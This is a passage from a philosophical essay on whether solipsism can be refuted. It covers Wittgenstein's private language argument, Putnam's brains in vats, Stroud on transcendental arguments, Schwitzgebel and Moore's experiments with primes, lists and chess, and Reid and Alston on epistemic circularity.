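- In a language, using a word correctly is different from seeming to use it correctly.
- Only other speakers and public objects can provide this difference.
- Therefore, there are other speakers and public objects.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts an argument much like this, and concludes that solipsism presupposes the very thing it denies.

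The fourth line is doubtful, because the diarist can check his experiences against one another. Suppose a taste of metal has always followed the sensation he calls "S". If he writes "S" one day and no taste follows, he has some reason to suspect a mistake. Wittgenstein compared such checks to buying several copies of the same newspaper to make sure a story is true. But the taste can fail to come when he expects it, whereas two copies of a newspaper can't disagree. Checking with other people also relies on memory. If I ask a friend whether a colour is mauve, I have to remember what "yes" means.

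Barry Stroud and Marie McGinn have defended Wittgenstein without relying on doubts about memory. On their view, concentrating on a sensation does not settle whether "S" stands for itches, for itches in the left foot or for sensations in general, so nothing determines what would count as another S. *Triangulation and the Private Language Argument*, which defends Wittgenstein in a different way, objects that leaving this unstated can be harmless. A parent who points at a spaniel and says "dog" does not state whether the word covers poodles, but children learn the word anyway. Children have an advantage over the diarist, however, because their parents will correct them if they call a cat a dog.

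### A language with one speaker

Philosophers disagree about how public a language has to be. The chapter *Language* distinguishes two readings of Wittgenstein, one requiring that several speakers actually share a language and the other only that they could.

The second reading is easier to believe, but it doesn't refute solipsism. A solipsist can say that other people would understand her if there were any. A castaway who had lived alone since birth might invent a word for coconuts that a visitor could learn, but that wouldn't mean a visitor ever came. The solipsist has the harder task of explaining how anyone could learn her words without real coconuts to point at, though she might say that a visitor with similar experiences could.

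The first reading would give a stronger conclusion. McCarty (2020), in *Solipsism for everyone*, calls this reading plainly false because some Native American languages have only one remaining speaker. This objection is a little hasty, since the last speaker of a language learned it from other people, while a solipsist believes she never had anyone to learn from.

Goldstein (2007) argues that the first reading would not refute solipsism even if it were correct. Suppose a man who thinks he has been playing correspondence chess for years begins to wonder whether the moves he receives come from another person or a computer. He can't settle this by reflecting that correspondence chess takes two people, because if the moves come from a computer, he has not been playing correspondence chess. In the same way, if language takes two people, someone who doubts that there are other people should also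 doubt whether she has a language or only something that seems like one.

A follower of Wittgenstein can answer that the two cases differ. The chess player can think "Perhaps I have no opponent" whether or not he has one. But if the solipsist has no language, her sentence "Perhaps there is nobody else" means nothing, and she has not doubted anything. This is a fair point, but it has the awkward consequence that I can't be sure I am thinking anything until I am sure that there are other people. It seems much more obvious that I am thinking than that every language requires at least two people, so a solipsist can reasonably reject this theory of language.

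Trying to persuade other people of solipsism, however, presupposes that they exist. Russell described a letter in which the logician Christine Ladd-Franklin said that she was a solipsist and was surprised that there were no others. A solipsist should not expect any others, or a reply to a letter. But solipsism could be true even if nobody could truthfully tell anyone else about it, just as a person can be saying nothing even though "I am saying nothing" is false whenever someone says it.

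### Brains that have always been in vats

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam used a theory of meaning to argue against a modern version of Descartes's demon. The sceptic says you might be a brain in a vat of nutrients, with a computer supplying all your experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* sets out the sceptic's reasoning: if you know you have hands, you know you are not a brain in a vat; but you don't know you are not a brain in a vat, so you don't know you have hands.

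Putnam's reply depends on semantic externalism, the view that the meaning of a word depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. He had already defended this view with a story that McCarty retells. On a planet called Twin Earth, the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes exactly like water but has a different chemical composition, which Putnam called XYZ. When people there say "water", they refer to XYZ, while we refer to H₂O, even if nobody on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. So what goes on in a speaker's head does not settle what the speaker is talking about.

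In Putnam's thought experiment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* describes it, the brains have always been in the vat, and their world contains nothing except them, the vat and a laboratory of supercomputers. All this came about by chance, so there was no programmer who had seen trees and might have linked the brains' word "tree" to real trees.

His argument goes roughly like this:

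- A word refers to vats only if there is the right kind of causal connection between vats and the speaker's use of it.
- A brain that has always been in a vat has no such connection. The vat keeps it alive, but has no more to do with its word "vat" than with its word "teapot". Its word "vat" refers, if to anything, to the vats in its simulated experience.
- When this brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is therefore false, because in its simulated life it is not a brain in one of those vats. It has arms and legs and goes for walks.
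- If I am not a brain in a vat, the thought is false when I think it.
- So "I am a brain in a vat" is false whichever I am.

The argument does not help someone whose brain was put in a vat recently. Suppose surgeons removed your brain last night and connected it to a computer. You learned the word "vat" from real vats, so it still refers to them this morning, and if you think "I am a brain in a vat", you are right. If you stay there for decades, your words may gradually come to refer to simulated things. Your thought would then become false, though your situation would be no better.

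Putnam's brains are also poor examples of solipsists, since they live among vats and computers. If externalism is true and only my experiences exist, my word "tree" presumably refers to experiences of trees, and I would be wrong to say "There are no trees". But I could still truly say "Only my experiences exist", because my word "experience" would have experiences to refer to.

The solipsist can reject externalism as well. McCarty points out that the Twin Earth story can refute the solipsist only if it assumes that there really are two substances alike in every appearance. The solipsist thinks that things differ only if they appear different, so she will deny that assumption. The story shows only that people can imagine such substances.

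### Knowing which thought you are having

Externalism also seems to threaten people's knowledge of their own minds. In 1700 nobody knew what water was made of. Someone on Earth who thought "Water is wet" was thinking about H₂O, and someone on Twin Earth who used the same words was thinking about XYZ. Neither could have discovered the difference by reflecting. It seems to follow that neither knew what they were thinking, and that they could have found out only through chemistry.

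This is a problem for Putnam because his argument shows only that the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false. To conclude that I am not a brain in a vat, I have to know that the sentence, as I use it, means that I am a brain in a vat. If its meaning depends on my surroundings, I may have to investigate them first, and the sceptic doubts that I can. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, says that this response to Putnam is widespread, and that it holds that if his argument worked, we could not know the meanings of our own words any more than we could know about the world. Ludwig argues that this response is mistaken.

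One defense of Putnam is that I can't be wrong about my own thoughts in this way. When I think "I am thinking about water", the word "water" means whatever it means in the thought I am describing. So my double on Twin Earth and I are both right, without needing to know any chemistry.

This answer is correct, but it may not give people the knowledge they wanted. Wittgenstein imagined a man who says he knows how tall he is and proves it by laying his hand on top of his head. The man can't be wrong, but he hasn't learned whether he will fit through a doorway. Likewise, a brain in a vat could go through Putnam's argument word for word, including the line "My word 'vat' refers to vats", and every sentence would be true as the brain meant it. Somebody who follows the argument and becomes sure that "I am not a brain in a vat" is true might still wonder whether it is true because they live in an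 ordinary world, or because they are a brain in a vat and mean something different by those words.

Putnam's defenders can reply that nobody can put this worry into words, because a brain that had always been in a vat would have no words for its real situation. That is true but not very reassuring, since someone deaf from birth can suspect that he is missing something about music without being able to say what it is.

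The conflict between externalism and self-knowledge is a problem for the solipsist too, because she starts from the belief that she knows her own thoughts better than anything else. If she has to know her surroundings before she can know what she is thinking, she cannot start there. She would then be less certain of her own mind than she supposed, but this would not prove that her surroundings exist.

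### What we must believe and what exists

In 1968 Stroud published an objection to transcendental arguments in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such arguments begin with a fact about experience or thought and conclude that this fact requires something to exist in the world. Stroud replied that *believing* that the thing exists would always be enough. For example, few people would save for retirement unless they believed they would live to be old, but it doesn't follow that they will.

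Stroud was criticizing a kind of argument that P.F. Strawson had made popular. In *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), Strawson argued that people can think of experiences as their own only if they can distinguish how things seem to them from how things are. He concluded that they must think of their experience as a route through an objective world. Anthony Brueckner later suggested that Stroud's objection applies to this argument, because its conclusion is about how people must think of the world, not about whether there is one.

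The same objection applies to Kant's proof. Perhaps I could not put my memories in order without believing in the Sun, but believing in it would be enough, even if the belief were false. To avoid depending on memory, a version of the proof by Dicker starts from the premise that I *seem* to be able to order my experiences. It concludes that I *conceive* of some of them as caused by things I perceive. As Chignell observes, a sceptic has no reason to resist this. Wittgenstein's diarist may likewise need to believe that something could correct him, but he could believe this even if nothing could, just as we sometimes believe people who correct our spelling in dreams.

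Putnam's argument is less vulnerable to this objection, because externalism says that reference depends on real causes and not on beliefs about them. But the argument then relies on externalism to connect thought with the world, and the usual reasons for accepting externalism are examples about water and other public things, which a solipsist does not believe in.

Stroud thought that two other premises could connect what we must believe with what exists. One is verificationism, the view that a belief makes sense only if people can tell whether it is true. The other is idealism, the view that the world must fit the way we have to think of it. Both are controversial, and anyone who could establish either could answer the sceptic without the transcendental argument.

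Kant's proof of the external world may rely on an odd premise, his own idealism. He held that space and time are forms in which things appear to us, and that we cannot know what things are like in themselves. On one reading, the objects in space whose existence he set out to prove are therefore not fully independent of minds, so even a successful proof would not establish realism. Guyer disagrees and thinks the proof can work without Kant's idealism.

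Stroud later defended a more modest kind of transcendental argument that aims to show "a connection solely within our thought". For example, anyone who thinks of a world independent of us may have to think of it as containing things that last. Nobody could discover that people hold this belief and that it is false, because people are themselves things that last. This gives the belief a special security, but a solipsist, who believes in neither other people nor lasting things, can agree that anyone who believes in the first must also believe in the second.

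### What is left of the charge

McCarty gives a mathematical argument that solipsism does not contradict itself. He imagines a solipsist who goes on using ordinary sentences but means something different by them. Let Ap stand for "it appears to me that p". Whenever she asserts a simple sentence p, she means Ap, and she uses "not" and "and" as everyone else does:

| What she says | What she means |
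|---|---|
| The kettle is hot | It appears to me that the kettle is hot |
| The kettle is not hot | It does not appear to me that the kettle is hot |
| The kettle is hot and the cup is full | It appears to me that the kettle is hot, and it appears to me that the cup is full |

Suppose the solipsist's theory led to a contradiction, p ∧ ¬p. If we write p* for what she means by p, then what she means by the contradiction is p* ∧ ¬p*. This is a contradiction in ordinary language, and it would follow from her ordinary beliefs about how things appear. So if those beliefs are consistent, her solipsism is consistent too. Nobody can refute her by valid deduction from premises she accepts either, because whatever follows from sentences that are true in her sense is also true in her sense.

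Her theory has strange results. When she leaves the kitchen and it no longer appears to her that the kettle is hot, the kettle is not hot. McCarty also found that a sentence can appear true to her and be false in her sense. Suppose she knows that two red bulbs are flashing in turn, so fast that they look like one steady light. It appears to her that something is red. But "Something is red" is true in her sense only if some particular thing appears red to her. She can't pick out either bulb, so the sentence is false.

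These results are odd but not contradictory, so this kind of solipsism passes the first test of coherence. It is a mild kind, since she can still say that her brother exists and that he corrects her grammar, as long as she means that he appears to. Explaining her view in a language she learned from other people may seem like cheating. McCarty replies that mathematicians showed non-Euclidean geometry to be consistent by modelling it in Euclidean geometry, yet its truth does not depend on Euclidean geometry. This is a good answer to a charge of inconsistency, but it does not answer Wittgenstein's question of how her words came to mean anything.

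Only some versions of solipsism pass the second test, that someone can state the view without presupposing what it denies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a true solipsist as someone who can attach no meaning to the idea of another person's thoughts. Such a person takes "pain" to mean "my pain". This version fails because she can't deny that other people feel pain if the idea means nothing to her. But a solipsist who understands what other minds would be and thinks there are none can say so to herself without presupposing that any exist.

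A solipsist still has to rely on memory, because she has stated a view only if she means the same by "experience" at the end of a sentence as she did at the beginning. She can't check her memory without relying on it, just as the rest of us can't check our senses without relying on them. If that is why she refuses to trust the senses, she should explain why she trusts her memory.

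## The external world as the best explanation of experience

If solipsism does not contradict itself, logic alone cannot refute it. Many philosophers think we should instead treat realism and solipsism as rival hypotheses about why experience goes as it does, and choose the one that explains it best. A detective does the same when comparing suspects' stories to see which best explains a broken window and muddy footprints. This method, called inference to the best explanation, is the abductive reply that 22% of philosophers chose in the PhilPapers survey. It is meant to provide good evidence for an external world rather than proof.

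### Russell's hungry cat

In *The Existence of Matter*, a 1912 book chapter, Russell conceded that nobody can prove that anything exists beyond themselves and their experiences, and that all of life might be a dream. But he thought the ordinary view explained experience better, and he used the example of a cat to show why.

Suppose you see a cat by the door, look down at your book, and then see the cat on the sofa. A real cat would have crossed the room while you were reading, but a cat that is only a set of your experiences would have stopped existing when you looked away and begun again on the sofa. By evening the cat seems hungry. You know from your own case how hunger grows between meals, but a cat that did not exist during the afternoon could not have grown hungry then, and patches of colour cannot be hungry. Russell thought conversation was even harder for the solipsist to explain,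 because it is difficult to believe that there are no thoughts behind what other people say.

Russell did not appeal to what other people see, such as ten dinner guests agreeing about a tablecloth, because a solipsist doubts that other people exist.

People also dream of cats and conversations, which is a problem for Russell's examples. He answered that science can partly explain dreams if there is a physical world, as when a banging door makes a sleeper dream of a sea battle. Schwitzgebel and Moore (2015), in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, find this inadequate because a solipsist can say something similar. If solipsism is true, the cat may be an imperfect projection of what she knows about herself. She can also predict the cat's behaviour with a rule simple enough for a kitchen timer to follow, such as that the miaowing gets louder the longer it has been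 since she seemed to put food down. A better argument against solipsism would need a pattern that is harder to produce.

### What a deceiver would have to copy

Most recent defenders of Russell's strategy have argued against Descartes's demon and its modern counterparts. Jonathan Vogel did so in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (1990). His basic idea is that a ball behaves like a sphere because it is one, while something that behaves like a sphere without being one needs a longer explanation.

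Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, describes Vogel's argument about a computer that feeds you false experiences. Suppose a breeze moves a sheet of paper on your desk. A "wind" file would have to make you feel the breeze and activate a "paper" file, which would make you see the paper move. The computer needs a file for everything that realists think is in the room, and the files must affect one another just as the real things would. The computer hypothesis therefore has at least as many parts as realism.

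Vogel argues that the computer hypothesis also needs extra rules. Two mugs cannot be in the same place at once, but two computer files can have the same number in the slot that stands for location unless a programmer forbids it. In a video game, a character may walk through a wall because a programmer forgot such a rule. Realists don't need to add the rule because it follows from the nature of space.

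Hasan doubts this example, because forces between particles may be keeping the mugs apart, and those forces could have been different. Geometry provides a better example. Going from your house to the shop by way of the station cannot be shorter than going straight there, whatever the forces are. But a demon that imagines a whole world laid out in space needs no separate assumption about geometry either, since it cannot imagine a detour shorter than a straight line.

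Laurence BonJour, another defender of the strategy, argues that explaining our experiences by a deceiver who models them on an ordinary world depends on the realist's explanation. The deceiver explanation works only if a real world would produce these experiences and the deceiver succeeds in copying its effects, while realism requires only the first condition. BonJour admits that the second condition would be no disadvantage if the deceiver were God, who could not fail to meet it.

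Hasan replies that the demon needs an idea for every object in the realist's world, plus an intention to deceive. A sceptic could drop the intention and say that the demon's ideas cause experiences by themselves. But then it is unclear why you see your kitchen and not a distant galaxy or the inside of an atom, since the demon is imagining all of them. The realist can say that only things that affect your sense organs affect what you experience.

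This gives realism a modest advantage. Gifford, in *Skepticism and elegance* (2013), argues that Vogel overlooks the gap between having a property and appearing to have it. A coin's being round does not by itself explain why anybody has an experience of something round. Hasan can fill part of the gap with geometry, which implies that a round coin projects an ellipse towards most points around it, but geometry does not explain how the ellipse leads to an experience. The demon's idea of a coin has to produce an experience too, so the gap seems to be a problem for both sides.

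Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, compares the hypotheses by how well they predict what we experience. To show how rare orderly experience is among the possibilities, he had a computer make 200 pictures, each with a million randomly coloured pixels. They all looked like static. A computer connected to a brain in a vat could likewise produce any sequence of experiences, and almost all possible sequences would be meaningless.

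This assumes that every sequence is equally likely, which is as doubtful here as it was when Prakash and colleagues assumed it about payoffs. Huemer gives another version that does not depend on this assumption. The scientists in charge of the vat might want to give the brain pleasure, make it laugh, or fill its mind with purple. Their equipment might be slow and their programs full of errors. Few of these possibilities would lead to a bland, ordinary life with no visible faults, so such a life would be unlikely if the vat hypothesis were true.

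However, a demon or a computer would also be outside the victim's experience, so these arguments help us choose between external worlds, none of which a solipsist believes in.

### Primes, forgotten lists and chess

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and his graduate student Alan Moore aimed their experiments at what they call radical solipsism, which rules out even an unconscious mind behind one's experience. Schwitzgebel was the subject, and on the day he referred to Moore as "seeming-Alan".

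Schwitzgebel allowed himself only what a solipsist could accept. He used his knowledge of his experiences, his memories since the experiments began, whatever concepts he found himself with, and the ordinary methods of reasoning and science. He did not assume that anything, including himself, had existed the day before.

Schwitzgebel first tried to draw the queen of clubs from a pack of cards by willing it, but drew the ten of diamonds. This doesn't refute solipsism, because solipsism doesn't imply that people control their experiences. When you close your eyes, you see shifting colours that you can neither predict nor control, and a solipsist can say that the rest of experience is like that. Schwitzgebel therefore looked for signs of something that could reason or remember better than he could.

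In the first experiment, a spreadsheet seemed to produce 20 numbers between 1,000 and 4,000, none of them divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Schwitzgebel spent about two seconds guessing whether each was prime. The spreadsheet then seemed to label each number "prime" or "nonprime", and he worked out the correct answers by hand. He repeated this with new numbers, guessing from Roman numerals.

In the second experiment, Moore read out 20 three-digit numbers twice. Schwitzgebel recalled as many as he could and then tried to pick them out from a list of 40. They repeated the test with groups of three letters and a two-minute delay. After each test, Moore showed him what was supposed to be the original list.

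Schwitzgebel had forgotten too much of each list to recognize it from memory alone as the same one, so Moore told him the rules that had generated the lists. The numbers came from the decimal expansion of 1/2012 (0.000497017892…), without the leading zeros. The letters were every other letter of the best-known lines of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, so that "I have a dream" became IAE, DEM. One repeated group was left out.

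Schwitzgebel checked by hand that the lists in front of him fitted these rules. The items he remembered from the original lists fitted them too, which would be a remarkable coincidence if those lists had come from anywhere else. Schwitzgebel and Moore put the chance of finding a simple rule that fitted seven remembered items by luck at about one in a million, even with a billion rules to choose from. Schwitzgebel concluded that the original lists had followed the same rules throughout, and that something had kept the items he forgot.

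Finally, the two played 20 games of chess, with about five seconds per move. Schwitzgebel thought he was bad at chess and tried hard to win.

| Test | Schwitzgebel | What he had to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, ordinary numerals | 11 of 20 right | Spreadsheet right on 19 of 20 |
| Primes, Roman numerals | 13 of 20 right | Spreadsheet right on 19 of 20 |
| Three-digit numbers | Recalled 7 of 20, recognised 14 | Whole list fitted its rule |
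| Three-letter groups | Recalled 8 of 20, recognised 18 | Whole list fitted its rule |
| Chess | Won 2 of 20 games | 17 losses and a stalemate |

Schwitzgebel and Moore say that a solipsist should not expect to lose at chess more often than chance. It is not obvious why she should expect an even contest, since an imaginary opponent might just as easily play terribly. The moves are better evidence than the score. Schwitzgebel repeatedly faced moves that surprised him and that he recognized as clever only afterwards. He pointed out that when people dream of losing to a chess master, the moves tend to be vague or wrong.

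### How much the first result counts

The strength of the spreadsheet result depends on how probable each hypothesis makes it. If the labels have nothing to do with which numbers are prime, we can treat each one as a coin toss. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways for 20 tosses to fall. One of them makes all 20 labels right, and 20 of them make exactly 19 right:

(1 + 20) ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.00002

Now suppose that something outside Schwitzgebel's experience calculates the answers and is right 95% of the time. Its chance of getting at least 19 right is the chance of getting all 20 plus the chance of getting exactly 19:

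0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.36 + 0.38 ≈ 0.74

The second hypothesis therefore makes the result about 37,000 times more probable than the first does. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Someone who began by thinking that unrelated labels were a thousand times more likely than a calculator should now think that a calculator is about 37 times more likely.

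Schwitzgebel later found that both of the spreadsheet's apparent mistakes were his own, one in long division and the other in converting a Roman numeral. With all 20 right in the first test, the ratio rises to about 376,000 to 1.

If he could recognise primes at a glance, his conscious mind might have supplied the labels. His own scores give little sign that he could, because someone tossing a coin would get 11 or more right about 41% of the time, and 13 or more about 13% of the time.

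### Adding a law of experience

These figures count against the hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to primeness, but a solipsist doesn't have to accept that hypothesis. She can say that experience has its own laws, one of which makes the word "prime" appear beside prime numbers, and she then predicts the result as well as the realist does.

Schwitzgebel and Moore accept that a solipsist's world could have laws. For example, when you move your eyes to the left, the scene shifts to the right, and perhaps the first experience leads directly to the second. But a law about primes would be much stranger. It would have to apply in the same way to 2333 and MMCCCXXXIII, which look nothing alike, and differently to 1867 and 1387, because only 1867 is prime. It would have to depend on what the numerals mean and on whether the numbers are prime, which Schwitzgebel had not yet worked out.

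Huemer explains what it costs to rescue a hypothesis in this way:

P(solipsism and the law) = P(solipsism) × P(the law, if solipsism is true)

The solipsist now predicts the labels, but only by adopting a more specific hypothesis that was less probable to begin with. Huemer compares the solipsist to someone in 1787 who rejects Newton's theory of gravity and says that God chooses to move the planets in ellipses. This predicts the ellipses perfectly, but only because the person wrote them into the hypothesis, since God could as easily have moved the planets in squares.

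Nobody knows how probable a law about primes would be if solipsism were true, and this limits what the experiment can show. Suppose the probability is 1 in 100 and such a law would make the labels right 95% of the time. The overall probability of the result under solipsism is then about 0.0074, and the ratio in favour of a calculator falls from 37,000 to about 100. Testing thousands more numbers would not raise the ratio further, because the law predicts those results too.

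Running a different kind of test is more useful than repeating the same one, which is a good reason to have run three. The law about primes doesn't predict that forgotten letters will come back. For that, the solipsist needs a law connecting what Schwitzgebel heard with what he later saw, even though he didn't remember it in between. Alternatively, Schwitzgebel could have made up the rule when Moore seemed to tell him about it, and it could have acted backwards in time on what he had heard earlier. The solipsist needs yet another law for the chess.

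Or she could replace them all with a single law, that her experience goes exactly as it would if there were an external world. No experiment could count against this without also counting against realism. Schwitzgebel's book *The Weirdness of the World* (2024), which retells the experiments, dismisses this kind of solipsism as derivative because it makes no predictions of its own. That is a fair scientific complaint, but it does not show that the theory is false, since its predictions are correct whenever realism's are. Any reason to prefer realism must therefore rest on something other than the two theories' predictions.

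### Whether realism is simpler

Russell thought an external world was the best explanation of experience because it was the simplest. Schwitzgebel and Moore find this odd, since realists believe in billions of people and far more objects, whereas a solipsist believes in a single stream of experience.

Which view is simpler depends on what we count. Solipsism has fewer things and fewer *kinds* of thing, because it has only experiences, but realism may have fewer laws. Hasan thinks all three matter, other things being equal. On Yudkowsky's approach, only the laws matter, and each extra bit needed to state them halves the starting probability. A ratio of 37,000 to 1 therefore corresponds to about 15 bits, or roughly two letters of ordinary computer text, and it is hard to see how anyone could state a law about numerals and primes that briefly.

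Realists have to include the laws of physics in their theory, and these take much more than two letters to write down. But the same laws cover the cat, the spreadsheet and the chess, so realists only have to include them once. If a solipsist adds a new law for each experiment, the solipsist's theory keeps getting longer.

A solipsist who copies realism, by saying that experience goes as it would if there were a physical world, is in a better position. She needs the laws of physics too, because she has to describe that world to say how experience would go in it. Adding that the world does not exist takes only a few more words. If we judge theories only by the length of their laws, hers is hardly worse than realism, and it may be better if we also count the things each theory says exist.

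I think the main weakness of the solipsist's theory is that it leaves a coincidence unexplained. The realist can say that Schwitzgebel lost at chess because Moore saw the weaknesses in his position and attacked them. If solipsism is true, nobody saw them, yet game after game the pieces moved as if somebody had. Mill's possibilities of sensation had the same problem. The solipsist can reply that this is just how experience goes, and realists must also stop explaining somewhere, perhaps at the basic laws of physics. But she has to stop much sooner, because she can only say of Schwitzgebel's lost queen that he would have lost it if there had been an opponent.

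Some philosophers doubt that simplicity and explanation are signs of truth. Bas van Fraassen argued that people value simple, explanatory theories because of their own interests, and that this does not make the theories more likely to be true. Beebe (2017), in *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?*, answers that sceptics rely on explanation too. If you see what looks like a zebra at the zoo, the suggestion that it is really a lion gives you no reason for doubt, but the suggestion that it is a cleverly painted mule might, because that would explain the stripes. Likewise, the demon and the vat are worrying because they would explain our experiences.

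This is a good reply to a sceptic who brings up demons. A solipsist could refuse to explain anything, but she would still find it hard to avoid relying on simplicity. Every time she has moved her eyes to the left, the scene has shifted to the right. That fits the law that the scene always shifts this way, but it also fits the law that the scene shifts this way until next Tuesday and then turns green. If she expects the first, she already prefers the simpler law, and she needs a reason not to prefer the simpler hypothesis when it includes an external world.

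### What the experiments leave open

Even if Schwitzgebel's results show that something exists beyond his conscious experience, it could be an unconscious part of his own mind rather than anything physical. He and Moore count that as external because radical solipsism rules it out, but many people would still call someone a solipsist for believing that only their own mind existed, including its unconscious parts. Such a mind would have to calculate quickly, store lists he has forgotten and try to beat him at chess, all without his awareness. A mind like that begins to resemble the wider minds that some idealists believe in.

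The results could also come from a demon or Berkeley's God. According to *The Weirdness of the World*, they reveal almost nothing about the external world except that it can support intelligence and keep its properties for a few hours. Realists also believe that the world contains ordinary things such as cats and computers, and to justify that belief they need the further arguments about deceivers and simplicity.

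The chess result is also evidence only for the loser. In a postscript to the book's chapter on the experiments, Moore agrees that he exists but is not sure he should accept that Schwitzgebel does. From his own perspective, he appears to be "some sort of chess-playing god", and winning 17 games gives him no sign of a mind better than his own. For such evidence, he would have to switch roles with Schwitzgebel and find something he was bad at.

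Finally, Schwitzgebel trusted his memory of that day and assumed that patterns in his experience were evidence of what lay behind them. He needed memory to compare his guesses with the correct answers, and even to know that he had made any guesses. A solipsist who believes only in the present moment can therefore reject all three results, since she has only a present impression that the experiments took place.

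## Why no mind can certify its own reliability

A solipsist who rejects Schwitzgebel's experiments because he trusted his memory is demanding proof that memory is reliable, and she won't allow the proof to rely on memory. Sceptics usually make this demand about the senses.

Realists can answer by making the same demand of everything else she trusts. She needs memory to know that she has a past, introspection to know what she is experiencing, and reasoning to conclude that nothing else exists. None of these is easy to check without using it:

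| Source of belief | A way to check it | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The senses | Look again, or ask somebody else | Seeing or hearing the answer |
| Memory | Read an old diary | Remembering that diaries keep what people write in them |
| Introspection | Pay closer attention to the experience | Introspection |
| Reasoning | Argue that valid arguments lead to true conclusions | Following that argument |

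According to the parity argument, if the lack of an independent proof is a reason to reject the senses, it is equally a reason to reject the other three.

### Two faculties from the same shop

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made the argument in 1764. In a passage reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, a sceptic tells him to give up every belief not grounded on reason. Reid asks why he should trust reason more than perception, since "they came both out of the same shop". If the maker gave him faulty perception, he argues, the same maker could have given him faulty reason too.

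Reid took the maker to be God, but the argument works as well if evolution made both faculties, or if nobody knows where they came from. A sceptic could object that the same source may produce one reliable faculty and one unreliable one, and that the senses have a worse record than reason, since straight sticks look bent in water and people wake from convincing dreams. But we find out that the stick is straight by taking it out of the water and looking at it, and reasoning goes wrong too. When Schwitzgebel's spreadsheet seemed to misjudge a number, the mistake was in his own long division.

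One of Reid's three reasons for continuing to trust his senses was that he could not stop, because perception carried his beliefs along as irresistibly as the Earth carried his body. This is probably true of everyone, but a belief that nobody can give up may still be false.

Reid also thought it would be foolish to stop believing our senses, because a man who did so would break his nose on a post, step into a gutter and end up in a madhouse. His editor, William Hamilton, objects in a footnote that this does not follow from idealism. Hamilton was right, since walking into a post hurts whether it is made of matter or of ideas, so an idealist also has good reason to avoid it.

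Finally, Reid said that when he looked back on his life, he did not find that his senses had misled him. Without them he would have died in one accident or another, and would never have learned the logic that sceptics use to raise their doubts. But to check whether his senses had misled him, he had to rely on his memory and on those same senses. Reid knew this kind of evidence was weak. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he said elsewhere that using reason to show that reason is reliable would be as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest.

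The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* explains that Reid considered belief in the external world sufficiently justified once he had shown that Descartes's demon was no more likely to exist than the external world. He was not trying to prove that there is no demon. His standard favours common sense even if the two are equally likely, and a sceptic may ask why we should then believe in either.

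### A goldfinch at the window

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) worked out what is wrong with checking a source of belief against itself. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I look and see that you are right. I check a large sample of other people's beliefs about what they see and hear in the same way, find that 97% are true, and conclude that the senses are reliable.

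An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is one of its premises. My argument that my eyes are reliable is not logically circular, because its premises are all about goldfinches and the like. But I had to trust my eyes to establish each premise. Alston calls this epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable.

Less direct arguments have the same problem. Beliefs based on the senses lead to successful predictions, and different observers usually agree, but we have to use our senses to check the predictions and to learn what other people observed. Alston also considers a Wittgenstein-style argument that without reliable senses we would have no common language and could not even ask whether the senses are reliable. He replies that, as far as reasoning alone can show, people might be born knowing a common language. We know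 only from observation that they have to learn it.

Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He thinks perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are plausibly all basic, but he does not claim to have proved this. Someone might still find an argument for the external world that uses reason alone.

Colin McGinn's *Proof of an External World* argues that the things we perceive must exist because they come in definite numbers. If lions exist, there is a definite number of them, even if nobody knows what it is. But there is no definite number of moles on Hamlet's back, because Hamlet is fictional. The sceptic can reply that we may be wrong to think that the things we perceive come in definite numbers. In an exchange with a reader, McGinn also says that Berkeley's objects have definite numbers because they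 exist in God's mind, so the argument does not favour matter over ideas. Even a flawless proof of this kind would require us to trust our reasoning, which, as Thomas Reid argued, comes from the same source as our perception.

Alston argues that an epistemically circular argument can still give someone a good reason to believe its conclusion. Suppose a belief based on the senses is justified as long as there is no particular reason to doubt it. Then my beliefs about goldfinches are justified before I have considered whether the senses are reliable, and I can use those beliefs to show that the senses are reliable. The argument fails only when used to persuade someone who really doubts the senses, because that person will not accept its premises.

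But believers in crystal balls could say the same. Alston conceded in a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, we can use its own record to show that it is. This kind of argument therefore doesn't help us decide which sources to trust.

Alston also showed that nobody can finish justifying their beliefs. To show that I am justified in believing there is a goldfinch, I have to appeal to the reliability of my senses, and to show that I am justified in relying on my senses, I have to appeal to beliefs like the one about the goldfinch. He compares this to tying something down, where we can secure any one belief as firmly as we like, but not also the rope that holds it and the rope that holds that rope. There are similar theorems about what a physical system can measure of itself, but Alston's argument doesn't depend on physics, and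 it applies equally to the belief that only my experiences exist.

### Solipsism of the present moment

Russell thought solipsism was appealing because all his data were private to him and no inference from one matter of fact to another is logically certain. But inferences about his own past are no more certain. In *Human knowledge* (1948), he argued that a defensible scepticism must reject every inference from what one is experiencing. A solipsism that allows for future experiences, or for past ones the solipsist has forgotten, has "no logical justification", because the principles that support those beliefs also support the ones she rejects. For example, if she infers from crumbs on her plate that she ate toast and forgot it, she can hardly object when someone infers from crumbs on the floor that there is a mouse.

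The Spanish-American philosopher George Santayana had made a similar point in the 1920s. He distinguished romantic solipsism, in which the one existing mind is a person with memories and a life story, from solipsism of the present moment, which accepts only what is before the mind now. He did not think romantic solipsism contradicted itself, since a lone mind could have had a long history and remember it correctly. But it would have no reason to think so, because its supposed past would be only a picture in its present experience. Physicists discuss an extreme case of this, the Boltzmann brain, which forms by chance and has false memories of an ordinary life.

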